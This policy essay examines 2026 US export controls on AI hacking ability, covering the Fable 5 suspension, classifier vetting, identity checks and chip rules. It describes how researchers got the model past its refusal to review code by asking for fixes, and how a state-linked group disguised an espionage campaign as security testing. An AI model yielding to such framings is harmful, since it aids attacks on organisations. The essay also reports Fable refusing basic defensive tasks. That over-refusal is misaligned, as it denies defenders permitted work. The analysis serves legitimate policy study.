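On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening. People kept adding their names, and Axios reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories included security executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, as well as Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the 2013 intrusion-software control.

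The letter's signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). Many already used other models for the same work. They thought Chinese models were only months behind and that the Chinese government probably had better ones in private. On this view, the order took tools from defenders while attackers kept theirs. According to SC Media, the signatories also asked that future restrictions be based on scientific evidence and go no further than public safety requires.

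Moussouris had read the Amazon research behind the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes.

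She argues that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. That seems right, because a test for a repair often has to trigger the original flaw, and the same script may also show how to attack a computer without the repair.

Independent tests support only part of the letter's claim about rival models. In a simulated attack by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to Krikorian. But Chinese open-weight models were further behind on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test, published in July, that used 41 recent flaws in the V8 browser engine. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, never ran arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so for about 20. The testers had turned off those closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would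 have got less from them.

SC Media reports that Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted one another. If other models are nearly as good as Fable, attackers gain little from it, but defenders also lose little when it becomes unavailable. The signatories could reply that weaker models matched Fable on the flaws in Amazon's report, but that Fable might still find more flaws across a large program. That would make Fable more valuable to defenders, but it would also give officials more reason to worry about a serious jailbreak.

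### The government's case for a short suspension

Trump adviser David Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to the warning. Officials had told the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order, according to sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

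If Amazon's method might have exposed the rest of Mythos's hacking abilities, a brief suspension was a precaution with little downside. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that did expose those abilities. But Moussouris and Anthropic describe the Amazon findings as ordinary defensive work, and the public evidence supports their account. Officials could reasonably have wanted a few days to check. It is harder to justify keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks over a demonstration that weaker models could reproduce.

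The bypass also gave officials little reason to restrict Mythos 5. Amazon's method got past Fable's safeguards, but Mythos users were vetted partners who already had a version with fewer safeguards. The suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would have been a better reason, but the administration could have addressed it by removing the suspected users.

### How tighter safeguards affect ordinary work

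Fable's safety classifiers are meant to block clearly dangerous requests and those that could serve either attack or defence. Anthropic also sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". The margin catches harmful requests that look innocent. It also means that a person who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material.

Anthropic gave Fable a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that signatories of the June letter noted Fable had become a joke among security workers on launch day because it refused basic defensive tasks. Much of the over-blocking was therefore Anthropic's choice and predated the order. The over-blocking also weakens the claim that the shutdown deprived ordinary defenders of the best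 security tool, since Fable already refused many of their requests.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's method got the model to do a borderline task inside this margin. Anthropic trained its new classifier to block the method anyway, so the extra false alarms are a result of the order.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give a rate for these false alarms. The rate matters because harmless requests probably far outnumber attacks. Suppose a provider receives a million programming requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless requests will block almost 10,000 of them a day. If tightening the classifier doubles that rate to 2%, it will block almost 10,000 more harmless requests and catch at most 100 more attacks. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic can do the calculation with real ones.

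Passing a blocked request to the weaker Opus 4.8 does less harm than refusing it. Opus can probably fix a simple memory error as well as Fable can, but if only Fable can find the error, the user doesn't benefit from the stronger model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this leaves the organisations that most need help more exposed, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos.

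She also thinks every American developer is now under pressure to tighten its safeguards to avoid a similar order. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive security research. Developers have reason to be cautious, but they haven't abandoned defensive work. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). SpecterOps (2026), a security company that signed the warning, says the warning called for giving more defenders access to advanced AI.

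### Exempting an activity or an organisation

In 2017, Wassenaar's members tried to spare defenders by exempting two activities, vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Anyone could use the exemption without applying to join a list. Project Glasswing and Lutnick's letter of 26 June instead gave access to selected organisations.

The table compares the two approaches, assuming that the activity exemption covered help from a hosted model.

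| Person asking for help | Exempt defensive activities | Exempt named organisations |
|---|---|---|
| An independent researcher abroad reporting a flaw | Allowed | Needs a licence |
| A foreign volunteer repairing an open-source program | Allowed if the rule covers repair | Needs a licence |
| An allied country's incident response team | Allowed | Needs a licence unless officials add it |
| A foreign engineer at an approved American company | Allowed for defensive work | Allowed for any work |
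| An intruder who claims to be a defender | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Forbidden unless she gets into an approved organisation |

Lists of approved organisations leave out many people who fix software. The letter of 26 June approved roughly 100 organisations, while about 200 had joined Glasswing before the shutdown, according to Shopifreaks (2026). Not all the approved organisations were Glasswing members, so probably at least half of the programme's members were still waiting. The letter's exemption for foreign nationals, as quoted by Reddie, covered "employees", so a small foreign firm contracted by an approved company might not have qualified.

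Restricting a model is especially hard on open-source maintainers. Glasswing helps them indirectly, because Anthropic and its partners search open-source code and report the flaws they find. But a volunteer who receives a hundred reports may need a strong model to check them and fix the flaws more than the company that sent them needs one to find a hundred more.

Lists also give a lot of power to whoever writes them. Lutnick chose which organisations could return to Mythos 5, and Anthropic decides whom to admit to Glasswing. A large bank can afford lawyers and security reviews to get on such a list, but an independent researcher can't.

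The activity exemption is fairer but harder to apply to a hosted model. Under the 2017 rule, the researcher sending information abroad is usually the exporter, and she knows why she is sending it. With a hosted model, the provider is probably the exporter, and it would have to either accept the user's stated purpose or find out who the user is.

A government could combine the two methods by letting everyone use a hosted model to repair code and write ordinary tests, and requiring vetting only for work that weaker models can't do. The provider would still sometimes misjudge which requests need vetting, but a maintainer could fix most bugs without approval.

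### Restoring access

A restriction on a hosted model is quicker to loosen than a ban on sharing exploit knowledge, which is an advantage for defenders. Defenders waited four years for the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response, but Fable was back 19 days after the shutdown. Officials can readmit users to a hosted model one group at a time, and the provider can relax a classifier without waiting for 42 governments to agree.

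But a provider can also remove access faster than any such ban could. Researchers who knew how an exploit worked in 2013 still knew it after the rules changed, and many kept working, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable in one evening. Restoring a model doesn't undo a break-in that happened while it was unavailable.

A hospital or power company that relies on a hosted model for security therefore needs a substitute ready. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in case they lose it. They note that Chinese companies now lead in releasing such models, so an allied government that follows this advice may end up preparing to use Chinese models to defend its hospitals.

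## Can the provider enforce a control on who gets which answers?

A researcher who sends an exploit to a customer can't tell who else will get it and can't take it back. The provider of a hosted model has more control because it handles every request. It can keep a record, refuse to answer, suspend an account or change the safeguards for everyone at once. A government that restricted some of a model's answers would expect the provider to enforce the restriction by checking who the user is and what the answer contains.

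Providers already use these powers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests and added classifiers. It also reviews activity afterwards for signs of misuse. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so two people can send the same prompt and get different answers.

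But a provider doesn't always keep or read all the data it could. Some business customers have agreements that exempt them from Anthropic's data retention. Others use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which does not yet let people review requests that an automated system has flagged, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

### Who is the user?

A control might depend on a user's location, nationality or residence status, or on who owns her employer. Suppose a Canadian engineer has a US green card, works in Seattle for the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, and is on a business trip to Tokyo.

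| Fact | The engineer | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Japan | Her internet address, unless she disguises it |
| Nationality | Canadian | Her passport |
| Residence status | US permanent resident | Her green card |
| Employer's owner | A Chinese company | Ownership records, if the provider can get them |

The June order would not have affected her in Seattle, because it did not apply to permanent residents. It could have affected her in Tokyo, because Lutnick's letter also required a licence for exports to any destination. Anthropic's own rules would bar her employer from using Claude in either city.

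A provider usually has a user's internet address and payment details. The address suggests where a connection comes from, but a virtual private network (VPN) routes the connection through a computer elsewhere. Some people in China use VPNs to reach ChatGPT or Claude, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A payment card shows the country of the bank that issued it, but people often keep their cards when they move.

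A provider can't learn much about nationality from either kind of data. *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, from the newsletter privacypointers, gives the example of a developer in Texas. A provider can block whole countries, but it can't tell from her connection whether she is a US citizen or has a visa.

An identity document helps only if it shows whether the user is a foreign person under US export law. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most states don't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them. A passport shows a nationality, but the engineer's Canadian passport would make her look like a foreign person even though US export law does not treat her as one. Someone with two nationalities can choose which passport to show. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driving licences and national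 identity cards as acceptable. Any of these establishes who somebody is, but not always their nationality.

Anthropic's new privacy policy does not clearly support HSF Kramer's view that it lets the company collect nationality data. Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before the order, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies. The new passages let Anthropic ask users to verify their age or identity, and let it collect an image of their identity document, the information on it and a scan of their face. They don't mention nationality or citizenship, though a passport would reveal the user's nationality. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply only to consumer accounts. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the checks were for a small subset of users and were unrelated to Fable or Mythos.

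The policy would therefore be little help with an order like June's, particularly for business customers' employees, many of whom never log in to Claude. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, which may pass on requests from foreign staff. The provider sees only the company's account, so a nationality control would require each business customer to check its own users.

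### Companies with Chinese owners

Anthropic does not offer its models in China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that Chinese companies were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic therefore barred any organisation controlled from an unsupported region such as China, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their staff would prefer not to.

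The rule is hard to apply. Anthropic's identity checks ask a business for its legal name, address and registration number, which identify the company but not necessarily its owners. Suppose a firm in Singapore belongs to a holding company, which belongs to an investment fund, whose main investor is a company in Shenzhen. Someone would have to trace each layer of ownership to find the Shenzhen company, and the records may not be public. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore are used to get around controls and acquire American technology.

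### Vetted access to hacking help

OpenAI and Anthropic now vet people who want more help with security work than the public gets. OpenAI announced its programme on 5 February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* and now runs it under the name Daybreak. About 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how vetting changes an answer. GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits a published flaw for an ordinary user but writes it for a vetted one. If the vetted user then asks it to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of approved specialists, carries out that request.

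OpenAI says Daybreak has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws, and individuals can apply for it. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and writing exploits, and normally accepts only organisations. Members of Blue still get GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards.

An individual who applies for Blue needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. The identity check only confirms who opened the account. The key helps after that by making a stolen account harder to use, but it can't stop the owner from helping somebody else.

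Anthropic's programme has three levels. Defense Access is open to individuals, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers. Red Team Access is for up to 75 people at an approved organisation. Specialized Access is for up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government.

For Red Team Access, a company's own testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Licence exception ACE depends on the same fact. Anthropic still relies partly on the applicant's word, but the applicant has given a name, an employer and evidence of the team's security work, and could lose access for lying.

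Anthropic's published requirements don't include a nationality test. If the Jakarta developer's program is open source, she could apply for Defense Access and expect a decision in about two days. Under the June order, Anthropic would have needed a government licence before answering her.

The programmes also limit access through other businesses. OpenAI allows Daybreak only for approved internal work. Anthropic will approve some services for outside clients, but not yet products that let those clients prompt the model.

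### The costs of checking people

Identity checks require users to trust companies they may never have heard of. Persona Identities, a contractor, collects and holds the documents and selfies for Anthropic's checks. Gizmodo reports that the chat platform Discord dropped a plan to use Persona after researchers found it had checked people's biometric data against government watchlists. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a separate incident in which about 2,500 files were accessible on a US government-authorised server, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. A researcher who studies government spyware may be reluctant to hand over a passport and a face scan to use the model, even if she has a good reason to need it.

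Collecting face scans also creates legal risks for the provider. An Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting them without proper consent, and Facebook settled a class action under it for $650 million in 2021.

Honest users can lose access because of a provider's error. By August 2026, OpenAI had removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. At that time, people who failed verification could not retry or appeal.

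A nationality check would also lead to discrimination. US immigration law forbids most employers to reject citizens, permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship status, and the EAR use that law's list of protected people to decide who counts as a foreign person. An engineer on a temporary work visa is generally not on the list. If she needed a licence to use the best tools and her colleagues did not, an employer would have a reason to hire someone else, and this part of the law would not protect her.

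### What does the answer contain?

Even if a provider knew who every user was, it would still have to identify the restricted answers. Suppose it receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The classifier catches 990 harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags 999,990 harmless ones, so only 990 of its 1,000,980 flags, about one in a thousand, are right. If staff spent a minute on each flag, they would need almost 17,000 hours.

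The table shows how much the false-alarm rate would have to fall if the classifier still caught 99% of harmful requests.

| Harmless requests flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | About 1,000 | 1 in 2 |

These numbers are invented, and few real ones are public. The 99% that Anthropic reports for Fable's new classifier covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that, at launch, Fable's safeguards sent requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not a false-alarm rate, because it includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking, and counts sessions, which can contain many requests.

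Civil liability is strict, so the provider could have committed ten violations if each of the ten missed requests produced a controlled answer. A more cautious classifier might prevent some of them but would also block many more harmless requests. The provider would still have an incentive to use one, because the law penalises missed requests but not false alarms. Since perfect compliance is probably impossible, a provider could keep tightening its safeguards indefinitely.

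The calculation treats every request separately, but an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to catch. At the rates above, an ordinary user who sends 100 requests gets about one false flag, while an attacker who sends 100 harmful requests gets about 99. An account's history can reveal much more than any single request, unless the attacker keeps changing accounts. That history is less useful for telling attackers from security professionals, whose legitimate work can trigger many flags. Vetting those professionals separately would make the remaining suspicious accounts easier to investigate.

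### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the group passed its requests off as defensive security testing. The model then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. Anthropic detected the campaign in September and cut off the accounts, but the hackers had already broken into a few of their targets.

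Anthropic's restriction on China did not keep the group out, and its safeguards did not recognise the requests as an attack in time. A nationality check might not have helped much, since an intelligence service can probably find someone with an acceptable passport. Asking for proof that the targets had agreed to the tests would have been a better obstacle. The hackers could have lied about that too, but they would have had to invent a client and supporting evidence.

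Anthropic could still review activity across the accounts and stop the attackers from using its model again, which a seller can't do with an exploit it has already delivered. But a licensing system is meant to stop a transfer before it happens, and by September the model had already done much of the attackers' work.

Strict liability could also discourage companies from reporting such cases. If some of the model's answers had been controlled technology, Anthropic's disclosure would have been evidence of its own violations. BIS usually reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily disclose violations, but a company's lawyers might still advise it to publish less. Other providers and potential victims would then learn less about how such attacks work.

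### Distillation by Chinese companies

Distillation is hard to detect from individual answers, because each one may be harmless. A classifier can't determine from a maths question whether the user will train a rival model on the answer. The provider has to look for unusual volumes and patterns across accounts. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, Anthropic's safeguards for Fable pass requests on certain subjects, including distillation, to Opus 4.8. That would give a distiller a weaker model to copy.

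On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They are right that AI developers commonly use it, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

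Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

Anthropic named distillation as a risk when it tightened its ownership rule a year before the advisory. Some of the alleged copying may have happened before that change or involved other providers' models, so the accusation does not prove the rule failed. But if the accusation is accurate, large companies got a great many answers from American providers that do not offer their services in China.

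Partial enforcement can still help against distillation. A developer copying a model needs a very large number of answers, so the provider has many chances to notice, and blocking half of the answers would slow the copying or make the copy worse. But an attacker may need only one explanation of one flaw, so blocking half of such requests would still let many attackers get what they wanted.

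## Would controls on weights or chips work better?

A provider that polices its model's answers must make millions of small judgements about strangers. Weights and chips are easier to track, because a developer holds only a few copies of its weights and advanced chips are physical objects shipped to an address. The United States has tried to control both. On 19 November 2026, BIS deleted a control on weights that it had never enforced, and in the same rule it began licensing chips based on whom a data centre serves.

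### ECCN 4E091

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that it also added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models. Developers of these models keep the weights private, as Anthropic does with Fable.

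The new entry, ECCN 4E091, applied to models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, more than any published model was known to have used. It did not cover published weights, or private models made by giving a published model a fairly small amount of extra training. Without the second exclusion, a hospital that adapted a large published model to its own records might have held controlled technology.

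Developers can add up the calculations used to train a model before they release it, so they would have known whether the entry applied to them. They can't check this themselves with the NSA's classified test. But the amount of training is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers can be better at hacking than its own amount of training would suggest. A fixed threshold would in time have covered many ordinary models and missed some dangerous ones.

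Nobody found out how well the entry worked. Morrison Foerster says that industry and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, and that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. It was still there when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but he relied on other provisions.

### What a control on weights can reach

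A control on weights works best on transfers abroad and on access by a developer's foreign staff. In both cases, someone moves or opens an identifiable file, and the developer's lawyers have a chance to apply for a licence first.

Theft is harder to prevent through licensing, because a thief won't apply for a licence. A control on weights would add a criminal charge against anyone who sent stolen weights abroad, and it would give the developer another reason to limit who can copy them. Preventing theft would still depend on the developer's security.

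Controls on weights don't restrict what a hosted model produces for its customers, who never receive the weights. But classifiers, customer vetting and account suspensions work only while the provider and its partners hold the only copies of the weights. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5 could run it without any safeguards, and no later order could switch that copy off. So a government that wants to restrict a model's answers has good reason to protect its weights first.

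### Licensing a chip by the data centre's customers

Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access itself. BIS instead attached its new restriction to the movement of advanced chips, which it already controlled.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds § 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS will consider applications case by case.

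"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

Suppose a company in Osaka buys 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers. A year later, it agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. The chips stay in their racks, and the Shenzhen company sends its data and programs over the internet. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, renting out computing power is a service, and nobody has exported anything to Shenzhen.

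The new rule is consistent with this. US export law treats a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer", which can need a licence even if the item never moves. When the Osaka company takes on its Shenzhen customer, its chips go from a permitted use to a restricted one, so it needs a licence for an in-country transfer. The law doesn't have to classify the customer's sessions separately.

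The Osaka company would stay under the threshold if it rented out only 700 chips, but not if it put 400 in each of two buildings and ran them as a single system. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them. BIS has also removed the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, so a Japanese server with American chips cannot be exempted on that basis.

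The rule is easier to enforce than a restriction on answers, for much the same reason that prosecutors could pursue FinFisher. A customer who wants a thousand chips negotiates a contract, and the operator can ask who owns the company before signing. BIS also expects operators to investigate indirect ownership. The Singapore firm with a Shenzhen investor three layers up would still be hard to identify, but an operator can spend weeks investigating a customer of this size.

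BIS doesn't trust such checks everywhere. It now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre serves, because it thinks diversion is more likely there. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. US officials already suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

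The weakest part of the rule is probably its exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable, but the exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, and the same chips can also train a language model. Unless the operator monitors its customers' work, it will have to trust what they say about it, as Anthropic did when the hackers of 2025 said they were testing their clients' security.

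### How much computing power does the threshold leave?

Companies below the threshold can still do a lot, but how much depends on whether they want to train a model or only run one.

It would take 760 H100s about ten years to carry out 10^26 calculations, the threshold at which ECCN 4E091 applied. This assumes they work at 40% of their theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, which is fair for a large training run. A Chinese company that can rent only this much computing power won't use it to train a rival to Fable from scratch. It could combine several unconnected data centres, but training a single model across them would be slow and awkward.

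Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold it, with some left over to run it, so 760 of them could run more than 40 copies at once. A small group of hackers would need only one copy, and they could also retrain an open-weight model to remove its remaining safeguards without coming near the limit.

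BIS's rule can slow the development of powerful foreign models, but its threshold is much less suited to preventing espionage, and it will hardly affect an attacker who uses an existing model. BIS's stated purpose is broader than slowing development. The agency says the controlled level of computing power can be used for "training or running" advanced models, and it lists weapons development and cyber-espionage among the dangers.

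### Does answering prompts count as supplying computing power?

An American company might run its own model in the Osaka data centre and sell answers to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Producing each answer uses the data centre's chips. If selling those answers counts as giving the subsidiary access to computing power, the chip rule also regulates hosted models.

Parts of BIS's explanation suggest a broad reading. BIS refers to "indirect" access and to power supplied "for" a company as well as to it. The exception for recommender systems also suggests a broad reading, since a recommender spends most of its time answering requests and would need no exception if only training counted.

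On the other hand, a Chinese retailer that rents chips for its recommender decides what those chips do, while someone who asks Claude to translate a menu doesn't. BIS describes the new control as a way to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, and compares it with the existing licence requirement for selling them chips. Buying a model's answers is a poor substitute for buying chips, except perhaps for distillation, where the answers are used to train another model. Judged by BIS's stated aims alone, the narrow reading seems better, but the operative definitions in § 744.24 take priority over those aims.

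This matters less for the most capable American models. Anthropic already refuses customers with majority Chinese owners. A provider would also cross the threshold only if restricted customers' prompts kept the equivalent of 760 H100s busy, and few single customers send that many prompts.

The location of the servers matters too. BIS says the control applies to data centres "wherever located", but the acts that need a licence are exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American company that buys a chip in the United States and installs it in Virginia does none of these. A provider can therefore probably run a model in Virginia for a customer in Shanghai without a chip licence, unless BIS finds another way to require one.

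### What BIS now thinks of earlier remote access

The rule raises the question of whether data centres were free to serve Chinese companies before November. The law firm Wiley thinks they were. Its client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), cites the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 and concludes that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

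BIS seems to take a stricter view. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. The disagreement is probably about the word "for". BIS has long required a licence for advanced chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. If a supplier sent chips to Osaka knowing that a Shenzhen company would rent all of them, BIS can argue that they were for the Shenzhen company from the start. The supplier can reply that they were for the Osaka company, which sold its customer a service.

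Both sides could cite BIS (2026) guidance dated 31 May. BIS reminded exporters that the headquarters rule still applied, but told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already held, provided they otherwise followed the regulations.

BIS had also begun to regulate remote users through the conditions of individual chip licences. A policy published in the Federal Register (2026) in January required some applicants to show that the buyer would screen remote users, and to list any remote users located in, or owned by parties in, China, Russia, Iran and several other places. The November rule extends this approach to chips that suppliers have already delivered.

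Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that keep operating without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily retrieve chips from a building in Osaka, but it can stop the owner from buying the next generation, which is a serious threat to a data centre company.

It is hard to tell how much this reflects a change of mind at BIS about what counts as an export. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen another BIS rule that BIS didn't write. The public can comment until 19 January, and the threshold is likely to attract much of the criticism.

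### How far behind are open-weight models?

Controls on weights, chips and answers are all much less useful if an adversary can download an equally good model. The best evidence comes from tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since published the weights.

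*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests by the British and American government institutes. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine to measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit. The stages are crashing the program, reading and changing its memory, taking over its flow and finally running any code. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours.

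| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench as a whole, because models get credit for the earlier stages. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month before, scored 24% and reached only step 11 of the network attack on average. Kimi was clearly better than anything available to download in June, but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation, though nobody has shown this.

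The institutes called these results preliminary. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since a model that succeeds once in ten tries could have a true success rate of anywhere from nearly zero to about 45%. The network also had no active defenders, set off no alarms and contained a route that its designers had left for the attacker.

The comparison may also exaggerate the practical gap, because the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Kimi may therefore be more useful to someone whose requests Fable or Astra would refuse, even though it is the weaker model.

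AISI also measured the gap more broadly in July, using GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It tested narrow skills at four levels of difficulty and the ability to carry out long attacks on simulated networks. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026. This is compatible with Kimi's poor results against the leading models, because open-weight models can get closer to the leaders and still fail at the hardest tasks the leaders can do, particularly writing a complete exploit for a modern browser.

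Frontier models have improved again since then. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Unlike The Last Ones, this network was hardened and had no planted way in, and the models did original security research to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. As in July, the testers had switched off the safeguards and there were no active defenders. A setup mistake also gave the models some extra access at the start. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new in the summer, had never succeeded.

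### How long does the gap last?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed it in July, which suggests a lag of roughly three months for a single success. The lag for dependable success is longer, since Kimi succeeded in one attempt in ten when the best closed models were succeeding in six or seven. The lag on browser exploits is longer still, and nobody can measure it until an open-weight model writes one that works.

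No open-weight model appears to have a public result on the network that Astra defeated, so the current gap at the top is unknown. Kimi's performance in July suggests that the gap is large, but newer open-weight models may already have reduced it.

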